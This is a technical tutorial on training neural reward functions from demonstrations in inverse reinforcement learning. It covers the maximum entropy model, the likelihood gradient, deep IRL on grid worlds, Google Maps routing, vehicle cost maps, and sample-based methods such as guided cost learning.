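# Training neural reward functions from demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

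## Demonstrations, reward functions and the maximum entropy model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from examples of behaviour, assuming that whoever produced the behaviour was pursuing that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. IRL is useful because people can often do a task far more easily than they can explain what counts as doing it well. Walking and driving are the usual examples, but Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even inserting a peg takes a non-trivial reward function when the task is judged from camera pixels.

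In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for Markov decision processes. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that behave well in a given domain. Work on neural reward functions mostly serves the second purpose. It represents the reward as a deep network and trains it on expert demonstrations and on the behaviour of a policy in training. The set of demonstrations is fixed and usually small, while a computer can generate as much policy behaviour as the computing budget allows.

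### The setting

For a robot arm putting a plate into a dish rack, the state s is everything relevant about the present moment, such as the joint angles and speeds and the plate's position. An action a is a set of motor torques. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after the arm applies those torques, and a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory τ, the resulting sequence of states and actions.

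A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. The discounted return of a trajectory of T steps adds these up:

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Papers from control engineering often replace the reward with a cost to minimise, c = −r.

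In IRL, we are given a set of m expert trajectories instead of a reward, for example twenty recordings of a person guiding the arm through the task, each 100 steps long. The goal is to find weights θ for a reward function r_θ such that pursuing r_θ would lead to behaviour like that in the recordings.

### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use twenty recordings. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state, without learning a reward function. This is ordinary supervised learning, and when it works, few methods are as convenient.

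Behavioral cloning can fail because the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call this failure covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those at deployment. A small error takes the policy slightly off the expert's path, where it has less training data. Its next error is therefore likely to be larger, and the errors compound.

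Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time in familiar states, over a task of 100 steps. If the arm recovered from every error at once, it would take one wrong step on average. If instead the first error took it to a state that no demonstration covers, and it never recovered, it would take about 37 wrong steps on average. This second case is pessimistic, and on tasks where the arm can easily recover from errors, the average will be much closer to one.

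The DAgger algorithm improves a learned policy by collecting expert data in the states that policy reaches. It runs the policy, asks the expert what the right action would have been in those states, adds the answers to the training set and repeats. This requires an expert who remains available during training, whereas IRL usually has only recorded demonstrations. IRL can instead use the learned reward to train the policy by reinforcement learning on states the policy itself reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. This helps only if the learned reward is sensible in states the expert never visited, which the demonstrations don't guarantee.

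### Why anyone wants the reward

The other argument for IRL is that a reward can be optimised again when conditions change. If the arm is given a longer gripper or a heavier plate, the recorded torques are wrong, but the aim is still to get the plate upright into a slot without chipping it. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a car crossing a city. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never drove through, whereas a reward that favours fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere on the map.

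Economists have worked this way for decades and call it structural estimation, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. In one of their examples, Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that researchers could not tell from past data what a lower tax would do. They instead estimated buyers' preferences under the old tax, then computed what buyers with the same preferences would do under other taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a 360-million-parameter reward over routes, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16–24%.

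All of this assumes that the inferred reward resembles what the expert wanted, but it may not, because demonstrations leave the reward badly underdetermined. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behavior. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, and neither does reward shaping, which adds terms that cancel along a trajectory. Gleave and Toyer regard such differences as harmless. They worry more about rewards that agree wherever the expert went and disagree elsewhere. For example, twenty recordings made beside an empty counter contain no evidence about whether knocking over a glass is bad.

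### Rewards as weighted features

Early IRL kept the problem manageable by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). A designer chose a short list of features φ(s, a), so only the weights w had to be learned. For the plate, the features might be whether it sits in a slot, how far it tilts, how hard it presses on the rack and how much energy the motors use.

Ng and Russell used linear rewards of this kind for large state spaces. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng then showed how a learner can match the expert's performance despite the ambiguity. With a linear reward, the expected return of a policy is w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] are the policy's feature expectations. If a learned policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the true weight vector has length at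 most 1, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the two expected returns differ by at most ε. The learner therefore doesn't need to find the true w, provided the true reward is linear in the chosen features.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing an optimal policy for those weights, which it adds to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. If the expert is imperfect, there may be no weights that make it better than all the alternatives, and the search may return w = 0 with a margin of zero. Later margin methods allowed some violations at a penalty, but they still assumed that the demonstration should beat every alternative under a single reward, and real demonstrations are too noisy to fit that assumption.

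### The maximum entropy model

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the comparison between policies with a probability distribution over trajectories. Many distributions match the expert's feature expectations, and the paper chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out.

The form of that distribution follows in one line. Write f(τ) for the discounted sum of features along a trajectory. Maximising the entropy −∫ p(τ) log p(τ) dτ, with a multiplier w for the matching constraint and λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, gives

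−log p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0,

so p(τ) is proportional to exp(w·f(τ)). The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Putting a general reward r_θ in place of the linear one gives the model on which most neural methods build:

p_θ(τ) = exp(Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)) dτ.

The integral runs over every trajectory that the dynamics allow. Z is the partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

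If the arm had only three possible trajectories, with returns 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, Z would be 11.1, and the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Poor trajectories are unlikely but possible, so one clumsy demonstration does not rule out a reward. The zero reward now implies that all three trajectories are equally likely, which is usually a bad prediction. Doubling the rewards raises the probability of the best trajectory to 87%, so the scale of the reward now also reflects how consistently the expert chooses better trajectories.

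Z is easy to compute when there are only three trajectories. But a robot arm with seven joints needs 700 torques over 100 steps, and even with only ten possible settings per torque, there are 10⁷⁰⁰ possible sequences. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing Z exactly is as hard as solving a full reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus. Many of the techniques in neural IRL are designed to avoid that computation.

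### Random dynamics and causal entropy

The formula for p_θ(τ) is correct when the dynamics are deterministic. For random dynamics, the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives a model that multiplies exp(return) by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. Gleave and Toyer show that this model wrongly favours risky actions that have a chance of a high return.

In their example, an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.1 and the agent receives each reward once, on arrival. The safe path then has a weight of exp(0.1) = 1.11. The successful shortcut has a weight of ½ × exp(1) = 1.36, and the failed one has a weight near zero. After normalising, the model puts 55% of its probability on the successful shortcut. No policy could achieve that, because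 the shortcut succeeds only half the time, and its expected return is −49.5. The model assigns probability as if the agent could choose whether the shortcut succeeds. Likewise, it would rate throwing the plate at the rack by the throws that land.

The remedy, which Ziebart and others published in 2010, is to maximise causal entropy instead of the entropy of whole trajectories:

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

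This counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of action given the present state, and leaves out the randomness of the world. The resulting policy picks actions with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

These are the usual equations for the value of an action and of a state, with a smooth maximum in place of a hard one. The average over next states is now taken inside Q, before any exponential, so good and bad outcomes offset each other as they should. In the example, the shortcut has Q = −49.5 and the safe path has Q = 0.1, so the shortcut's probability is almost zero. With deterministic dynamics, the two kinds of entropy lead to the same model. Many neural methods keep the simpler trajectory formula and assume deterministic dynamics. This assumption is reasonable for a robot arm with good motors, but much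 less so for a car in traffic.

The randomness in the maximum entropy model has at least two interpretations. Gleave and Toyer describe it as a way to treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that economists had derived the same choice probabilities by assuming that people always take their best option but respond to influences the observer cannot measure. Rawat and Rust also doubt that anyone values randomness in their own behaviour for its own sake. The equations do not determine which interpretation is right, but the answer affects how a robot that optimises the fitted reward will perform. If the variation in the demonstrations is error, the robot should outperform the demonstrator. If it reflects something the demonstrator noticed but the state description omits, the robot will remove behaviour that was there for a reason.

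### Occupancy measures

Feature expectations compress a policy's behaviour into a few numbers. The occupancy measure keeps all of it that a reward on states and actions can depend on:

ρ_π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)],

where the indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. The expected return is then the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function. Matching feature expectations secures this only for rewards that are linear in the chosen features. With continuous states and torques ρ_π becomes a density, and the expert set supplies only a scatter of points from it, 2,000 for the twenty recordings of the arm.

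### From features to a reward network

A linear reward over hand-made features can depend on a combination of conditions only if the designer included that combination as a feature. For example, pressing hard may be fine when the plate is over a slot and bad anywhere else. A reward network takes the raw state and action, or even a camera image, and learns useful combinations along with their weights.

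Non-linear rewards lack two advantages of linear ones. With linear rewards, the maximum entropy problem is convex, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, and the fitted model is justified as the least committed one that matches the features. Gleave and Toyer say this justification does not hold for non-linear rewards, but they report that maximum likelihood, which chooses θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the model, still appears to work well in practice.

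A network also has far more ways to fit the data. With 100,000 weights, it may be able to give high reward at exactly the 2,000 recorded points and low reward everywhere else, which a reward function with four feature weights cannot do. That network would account for the recordings almost perfectly but be useless for a plate that starts an inch to the left.

Such a network is trained by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm draws a small random subset of the data, called a mini-batch, and computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve the objective on that subset. It moves the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats with a new mini-batch. Each step takes little compute but is noisy. When the objective is a plain average over examples, the average direction of these steps is the one that most improves the objective on the full dataset.

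## How the likelihood gradient passes through a reward network

Each step of maximum-likelihood training updates the reward network along the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood. This gradient is the difference between two averages, one over the expert's behaviour and one over the behaviour that the current reward would produce.

### Deriving the gradient

Start with deterministic dynamics, a single starting state and no discounting (γ = 1). The model gives a trajectory the probability exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z(θ), so the average log-likelihood of the m demonstrations is

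L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ R_θ(τᵢ) − log Z(θ).

The first term is easy to differentiate, because a return is just a sum of network outputs. For the second, the chain rule gives

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) ∫ exp(R_θ(τ)) ∇R_θ(τ) dτ = ∫ p_θ(τ) ∇R_θ(τ) dτ.

Dividing by Z turns the exponentials back into probabilities, so the gradient of log Z is the average of ∇R_θ over trajectories drawn from the model itself. Putting the two terms together,

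∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where π is the policy that is optimal for r_θ with the entropy bonus. A small step in this direction raises the reward along the recorded trajectories and lowers it along the trajectories that π produces. If π already behaves like the expert, the two averages cancel and the weights stay where they are.

For random dynamics, Gleave and Toyer reach the same result through the soft values Q and V. The log-probability of each recorded action is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), and Q contains the average value of the next state. When these terms are added up along a demonstration, each V cancels against the one before it, and what remains is the return minus V(s₀). The value of the starting state therefore does the job of log Z. Its gradient follows from the definition of V as a log-sum-exp:

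∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) = E_π[∇r_θ(s, a) + γ ∇V(s′)].

Applying this repeatedly gives the average of Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) under π, as before but with discounting. The policy depends on θ, but its derivative does not appear because π already maximises return plus entropy, so a small change in π has no first-order effect on V.

When γ is below 1, the objective raises the probability of each action to the power γᵗ, so it is no longer a true likelihood. The cancellation also assumes that the next states in the demonstrations occur as often as the dynamics predict. A finite set of demonstrations won't satisfy this exactly when the dynamics are random, although Gleave and Toyer consider the assumption a reasonable approximation for large sets.

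### From visit counts to weights

The gradient is easier to interpret with the rewards separated from the weights. Suppose for a moment that the reward of every state-action pair could move independently. Then

∂L/∂r(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a),

where ρ_E is the occupancy measure estimated from the demonstrations and ρ_π is that of the current policy. If the expert's arm holds the plate above a slot for 30 steps of an undiscounted run and the policy's arm does so for 10, the derivative there is +20. If the policy spends 20 steps more than the expert pushing the plate against the rim of the rack, the derivative there is −20.

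A network's outputs can't move independently, because they share weights. The chain rule deals with this:

∇L(θ) = Σ_{s,a} [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] ∇r_θ(s, a).

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a network, evaluates this sum efficiently. It starts from the difference in visits, which replaces the error between output and label used in supervised learning, because no state is labelled with its correct reward. A programmer can treat the visit differences as constants, multiply them by the network's outputs, add up the products and differentiate the total with ordinary deep learning software.

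With a linear reward, ∇r_θ(s, a) is the feature vector φ(s, a), and the formula reduces to the difference between the expert's and the policy's feature expectations. With four features, training stops when all four expectations match. A network with 100,000 weights has far more conditions to meet, and if it is flexible enough, its gradient vanishes only when the policy visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does.

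Demonstrations leave some rewards undetermined, such as the reward for knocking over a glass. If neither the expert nor the current policy ever knocks one over, the formula gives a derivative of zero for that reward, and the network's output for it changes only as a side effect of corrections to other rewards.

### Three actions and ten demonstrations

Suppose the arm makes a single choice among three slots, and the reward consists of three free numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃. The model's policy chooses slot j with probability exp(rⱼ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)). With all rewards at zero, the policy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If ten demonstrations split 8, 1 and 1, the gradient is

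(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) − (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) = (0.47, −0.23, −0.23).

After one step with a learning rate of 1, the rewards equal these values. The policy now picks the first slot 50% of the time, and the gradient has shrunk to (0.30, −0.15, −0.15). Training stops when the policy is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which requires the first reward to exceed each of the others by log 8 ≈ 2.08. The components of the gradient always add up to zero, so the sum of the rewards stays the same and they end at (1.39, −0.69, −0.69). Adding 100 to all three rewards would not change how well they fit the data.

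When all ten demonstrations choose the first slot, the first component of the gradient is 1 − π₁, which is positive for any finite rewards. Widening the gap between the first slot's reward and the others therefore always raises the likelihood, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The policy picks the first slot 79% of the time at a gap of 2, 98.7% at 5, and 99.99% at 10. The gap grows more and more slowly during training. Once it is large, running ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3.

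An expert who picks the first slot 90% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so ten such choices needn't mean that the expert is perfectly consistent. The usual way to keep the rewards finite is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Here, subtracting (λ/2)(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²) from the average log-likelihood gives a finite optimum, where the gap between the first slot's reward and the others' is about 4.2 for λ = 0.01 and about 6.2 for λ = 0.001. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on the programmer's choice of λ, although the demonstrations still determine which slot is best.

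### Maximum Entropy Deep IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this gradient to a neural reward function in one of the first deep extensions of maximum entropy IRL. Their method works on a grid of states with known dynamics, and each iteration runs as follows:

1. The network reads the features of every cell and outputs a reward for each one.
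2. Soft value iteration computes the policy for those rewards. It sets V to zero at the goal and to minus infinity elsewhere, then applies the equations for Q and V repeatedly until the values stop changing by more than a small tolerance.
3. The algorithm places a probability of 1 on the starting cell and pushes it forward one step at a time, according to the policy and the dynamics, removing whatever reaches the goal. Adding up the probabilities over time gives the expected number of visits to each cell.
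4. It subtracts these visits from the demonstrator's, and backpropagation carries the difference into the weights, together with a weight decay term.

The calculation sums over exponentially many trajectories without random sampling. It does this by moving probabilities from cell to cell, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the grid.

The network had two hidden layers and was fully convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every position on the grid. In the main experiments each filter covered a single cell, so a cell's reward depended only on that cell's features. Wulfmeier and colleagues generated the demonstrations from the optimal policy for a known reward, replacing 30% of the actions with random ones to imitate an imperfect expert. They then optimised a policy for each method's learned reward and scored the method by how much less value that policy achieved under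 the true reward than the optimal policy did.

The first benchmark, Objectworld, is a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell has positive reward if it is within 3 cells of one colour and within 2 of another, negative reward if only the first condition holds, and zero reward otherwise. The original linear method couldn't represent this reward well. A method based on Gaussian processes, which infer a cell's reward from the rewards at similar, selected reference points, needed only a few demonstrations. The network matched it as the number of demonstrations grew, but was slightly more prone to overfitting when the researchers added irrelevant colours.

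The network outperformed the Gaussian process method on the second benchmark, Binaryworld. Each cell is red or blue, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so two blocks that differ in a single cell can have opposite rewards. This is hard for the Gaussian process method because it predicts similar rewards for similar features. It needed demonstrations that covered many of the 512 possible blocks, and its estimates were poor for the blocks they left out. The network learned the counting rule and also did best on new, randomly generated grids.

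In a further test, a five-layer network received only the objects in each cell instead of prepared features, and used wider filters to combine neighbouring cells. It needed more demonstrations but approached the performance of the network with ideal features. All of these tests used toy problems with about a thousand states. They showed that the gradient could train a non-linear reward, and that the extra flexibility required more data.

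### What the exact calculation requires

Soft value iteration and the propagation of visits both use the transition probabilities, so the dynamics must be known. Both also go through every state and must be rerun after each reward update. On Objectworld, with five actions per cell, one pass covers 5,120 state-action pairs. A seven-jointed arm has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states, without including the plate. For such problems, later methods estimate the policy average from samples.

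Making the reward depend only on the current state is also restrictive, because an agent that must visit several places in a fixed order needs to know which ones it has already visited. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) inferred the stages of a task by asking a demonstrator to try out sequences of subgoals, then added the stage to the state. On the most complicated navigation tasks, their policies succeeded at least nine times as often as the baselines' policies.

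Memarian and colleagues computed the gradient by differentiating the log-probabilities of the recorded actions through Q and the policy. This method doesn't rely on the values cancelling along a demonstration, so it avoids the approximation that Gleave and Toyer describe for small datasets with random dynamics. It still requires a known model and solving for Q again at every update.

### Route planning at the scale of the world

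Road networks suit the exact method unusually well because their dynamics are known and simple, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats road segments as states and permitted turns as actions, which gives 200 million states. But each destination creates its own decision problem because the trip ends there, so in principle every demonstration in a mini-batch needs a separate round of value iteration.

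The Google researchers divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and trained the models in parallel. They also merged segments that offer no choice of turn and split unusually busy junctions, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. Their main approximation, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that drivers weigh all possible routes for the next H steps and follow the single best route after that. RHIP uses soft value iteration for the first H steps and Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path method, for the rest.

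An infinite H recovers the full maximum entropy method, while H = 0 gives a margin method that compares the demonstration with only one other route. The best setting, H = 10, was useful mainly for its speed. It trained 70% faster than the full method but was barely more accurate. In nine trial metropolitan areas, the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's on 50.3% of trips, against 50.1% for the full method.

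Almost all of the 360 million parameters that Rawat and Rust cite are separate numbers, one for each connection in the road graph. The neural network has two hidden layers of 18 units and only about 144,000 parameters across all regions. The results below are for driving in the nine trial areas, using RHIP.

| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Exact route match | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
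|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| One number per connection | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Network plus one number per connection | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The network raises the share of matched routes by less than a percentage point over a linear reward, while the individual road parameters raise it by about four. With enough trips, the model can learn that a particular road is better or worse than its description suggests. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, and the model learned to send drivers through it. The network has a much larger effect on the likelihood, which the maximum entropy method optimises. But a navigation service recommends only one route, so it can benefit from a reward that ranks the best route correctly even if it assigns poor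 probabilities to the others.

The final driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It raised exact matches worldwide to 49.6%, from 42.8% for a baseline of travel times plus hand-tuned penalties. That is a relative gain of 16%, the low end of the published 16–24% range. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that learning a reward was more practical than learning a policy for routing. Google can compute the reward of every connection once, store the results and run a fast graph search for each request. A learned policy would have to take the destination as an input and run at every step of every route.

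Even with known dynamics, Z can be infinite. A driver on a road network can drive in loops, so there are infinitely many routes to any destination, and Z is finite only if the weight of each route falls faster with length than the number of routes grows. Suppose there are always two ways to continue without arriving, and each step has reward r. Then there are 2ⁿ unfinished routes of n steps, each with weight exp(nr), and their total weight shrinks with n only if r is below −log 2 ≈ −0.69. Starting from zero reward, which caused no problem for the three slots, therefore makes the loss infinite here.

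The Google researchers proved a general version of this condition in terms of the eigenvalues of the road graph. They saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them by starting from the hand-tuned baseline, choosing learning rates carefully and stopping training in time. RHIP with a finite horizon, discounting, and a fixed limit on route length each avoid the problem.

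In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel modelling, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) write that the field's main computational burden is still solving a new problem for each destination. They suggest compressing graphs, starting each calculation from an earlier solution, and learning value estimates that several destinations can share. They also find little evidence on how learned travel rewards perform on a different network or after a real change such as a new toll.

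### Reward maps for vehicles

Some recent robots use the same gradient on a smaller map that moves with them. A network turns camera and laser data into a grid of rewards or costs around the vehicle, and a planner finds a path across it. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot driving through parks and city streets. Most of the system is a 25.5-million-parameter perception network, trained to reproduce the outputs of large vision models. IRL then fits a reward on top of the network's features, using expert routes and alternatives that people have marked as undesirable. Across six urban environments, the robot needed 70% fewer human interventions per mission than existing methods, and it completed a two-kilometre route in an unfamiliar area with one intervention.

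*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trained an off-road vehicle on about four hours of expert driving. Its map covers 100 × 100 metres with 62,500 cells, each 40 centimetres wide. For each 50-metre stretch of driving, a planner with a simple model of the vehicle's steering samples a good path under the current costs. Training then backpropagates the difference between this path's cell visits and the expert's through the network. Because it uses one good path instead of the full distribution over paths, this method is near the H = 0 end of the Google researchers' range.

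In experiments with this system, a large network learned little from visit differences alone. On held-out terrain at the main site, the average distance score between the planned and expert paths was 1.77 for a large network trained only on demonstrations and 1.52 for a much smaller one. The large network's score improved to 1.39 when it also had to predict the parts of the map that the vehicle would see later. This extra task supplies a target for many cells in every scene, whereas a demonstration gives no direct training signal for cells that neither path enters.

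Driving tests on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course gave less clear results. The small network needed four interventions. The large one needed two, or one when a more cautious planner assigned higher costs to uncertain cells. A hand-designed cost function, with coefficients tuned by IRL and applied to the predicted map, also needed one intervention. It was faster than the cautious version of the learned costs, at 5.2 metres per second against 4.5, but its intervention was for a collision, while the cautious version had no collisions.

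## Estimating the gradient from policy samples

The exact calculation is impossible for a robot arm pushing a plate into a rack, because the states are continuous and nobody has an accurate formula for how a plate slides against wire. Z is then an integral over hundreds of dimensions that no one can evaluate. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the same integral is intractable in many other probabilistic models, which differ mostly in how they handle it.

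An engineer can still run the arm. Each run gives a trajectory that follows the true dynamics, so no one has to write those dynamics down. Sample-based IRL estimates both Z and the gradient from these runs.

### Importance sampling

Let q(τ) be the probability density with which some sampling policy produces the trajectory τ. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral turns Z into an average:

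Z(θ) = ∫ q(τ) [exp(R_θ(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ = E_q[w(τ)], where w(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / q(τ).

The importance weight w corrects for sampling from q. A trajectory that q rarely produces gets a large weight because it represents similar ones that the sample lacks. The estimate of Z is the mean weight of the n sampled trajectories.

Since q doesn't depend on θ, the derivative of wⱼ is wⱼ ∇R_θ(τⱼ). Putting the estimate of Z into the log-likelihood and differentiating gives

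∇L(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ ∇R_θ(τᵢ) − Σⱼ (wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ) ∇R_θ(τⱼ),

where i runs over the demonstrations and j over the samples. The second term is a weighted average that replaces the average over the optimal policy. Dividing by the sum of the weights means that q need only be correct up to a constant factor. In code, each demonstration gets the coefficient 1/m and each sample gets −wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ, and backpropagation does the rest.

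For the arm with three possible trajectories, the returns are 2, 1 and 0, and Z is 11.1. If q assigns each trajectory a probability of one third, the weights are 22.2, 8.2 and 3, which average 11.1. If q instead assigns 98% to the worst trajectory and 1% to each of the others, the weights are 739, 272 and 1.02. Their expected value is still 11.1, but an estimate from ten samples is almost always far off. There is an 82% chance that all ten samples are the worst trajectory, which gives an estimate of 1.02. If one is the best trajectory and the other nine are the worst, the estimate is 75.

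The denominator of each weight is q(τ), the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. With deterministic dynamics, only the actions are random, so the policy's action densities are enough to compute the weight. With random dynamics, the transition probabilities cancel if the model of the expert includes them too. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses this cancellation to estimate the gradient without a model of the environment. If the model of the expert leaves out the transition probabilities, the weights can't be computed without knowing them. Including them is more convenient, but the resulting model overrates a risky shortcut. An appendix to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) discusses both versions.

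### Choosing what to sample

The estimate is best when q(τ) is proportional to exp(R_θ(τ)), because every weight then equals Z and a single sample gives Z exactly. But this ideal q is the trajectory distribution of the entropy-regularised optimal policy, and sampling was meant to avoid the computationally demanding step of finding that policy. The ideal q also changes with each gradient step because, as Shkurti points out in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, the step changes the cost function.

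The first sample-based methods kept q fixed. Boularias and colleagues sampled with a uniformly random policy on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and on a 50 × 50 grid, using ten demonstrations for each. On the racetrack, the learned reward led to nearly optimal driving. On the grid, ten random trajectories were enough to recover a reward similar to the true one, while a method that first learned the transition probabilities failed to recover the reward at the goal.

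They also tried their method on ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. From ten recorded human throws and 1,000 sampled trajectories, the method learned a reward with which policy search reached a 100% success rate. However, the reward was linear in 290 hand-made features, including a flag for the ball being in the cup, and the search started from slightly altered versions of seven other human throws. A fixed q can work when the features already capture most of what matters for the task.

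Random torques would hardly ever bring a plate held by a robot arm near the rack, so path integral IRL samples close to the demonstrations instead. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan et al., 2013) used it to learn costs for grasping and other manipulation tasks. The method needs the demonstrations to be only locally optimal, meaning better than small variations on themselves, and its objective is convex when the costs are linear.

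However, the data then contain only the demonstrations and small variations on them. In *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson applied the method to pushing a probe between soft objects, as a surgeon might between organs. They wanted to learn how sensitive each object was. If neither a demonstration nor any sample around it touches an object, the data contain nothing about that object's sensitivity. They therefore generated new tasks for the expert to demonstrate, chosen so that the demonstrations would rank all the objects that could be compared.

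In a more recent example, *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) gave a path integral method 20 noisy variations on one demonstration of a point moving around obstacles to a goal. The method failed to learn a cost that avoided the obstacles. Local sampling may not be the only reason, because they attribute the failure to two opposing features that are hard to balance. Their own method computes the best trajectory under each new cost estimate and uses it as the next sample. It kept only the latest trajectory and converged in two to six iterations on the three point-mass tasks, but it needs a dynamics model and a cost that is linear in chosen features.

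A fixed q is riskier when the reward is a neural network. The network can assign a high reward to slamming the plate into the rack, and if no sample includes a slammed plate, that mistake affects neither the estimate of Z nor the gradient. A policy trained on the current reward would quickly start slamming plates. Those runs would become samples, and the next update would lower their reward.

### Guided cost learning

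Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) built this correction into the algorithm in *Guided Cost Learning*. They let q be the policy in training, so that reinforcement learning moves it towards the best sampling distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, shows why this works without knowing Z:

KL(q ‖ p_θ) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p_θ(τ)] = E_q[log q(τ)] − E_q[R_θ(τ)] + log Z(θ).

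The last term doesn't depend on q, so making q as close as possible to p_θ means maximising expected return plus entropy. A reinforcement learning algorithm can do this from samples alone.

The policy in their experiments is a simple controller. At each of 100 time steps it computes the torques as a linear function of the state and adds Gaussian noise, with separate coefficients for every step. Its density is easy to calculate, as the weights require. The algorithm runs as follows:

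1. Start with a random controller, or fit one to the demonstrations so that it roughly follows their average.
2. Run the controller on the robot and record the trajectories. The simulated experiments used five per iteration.
3. Add these trajectories to a pool that holds every sample so far.
4. Update the cost network by stochastic gradient steps, using demonstrations and samples from the pool. Small batches also need some demonstrations among the samples, or the objective can become unbounded.
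5. Improve the controller under the new cost, using only the latest trajectories. The algorithm fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step, solves for the best controller under that model, and limits the KL divergence between the new controller and the old one.
6. Return to step 2. At the end, keep both the cost and the controller.

The KL limit keeps the controller near the trajectories used to fit the linear dynamics, because the fitted model is accurate only there. It also keeps the controller from fitting an early, poor estimate of the cost too closely.

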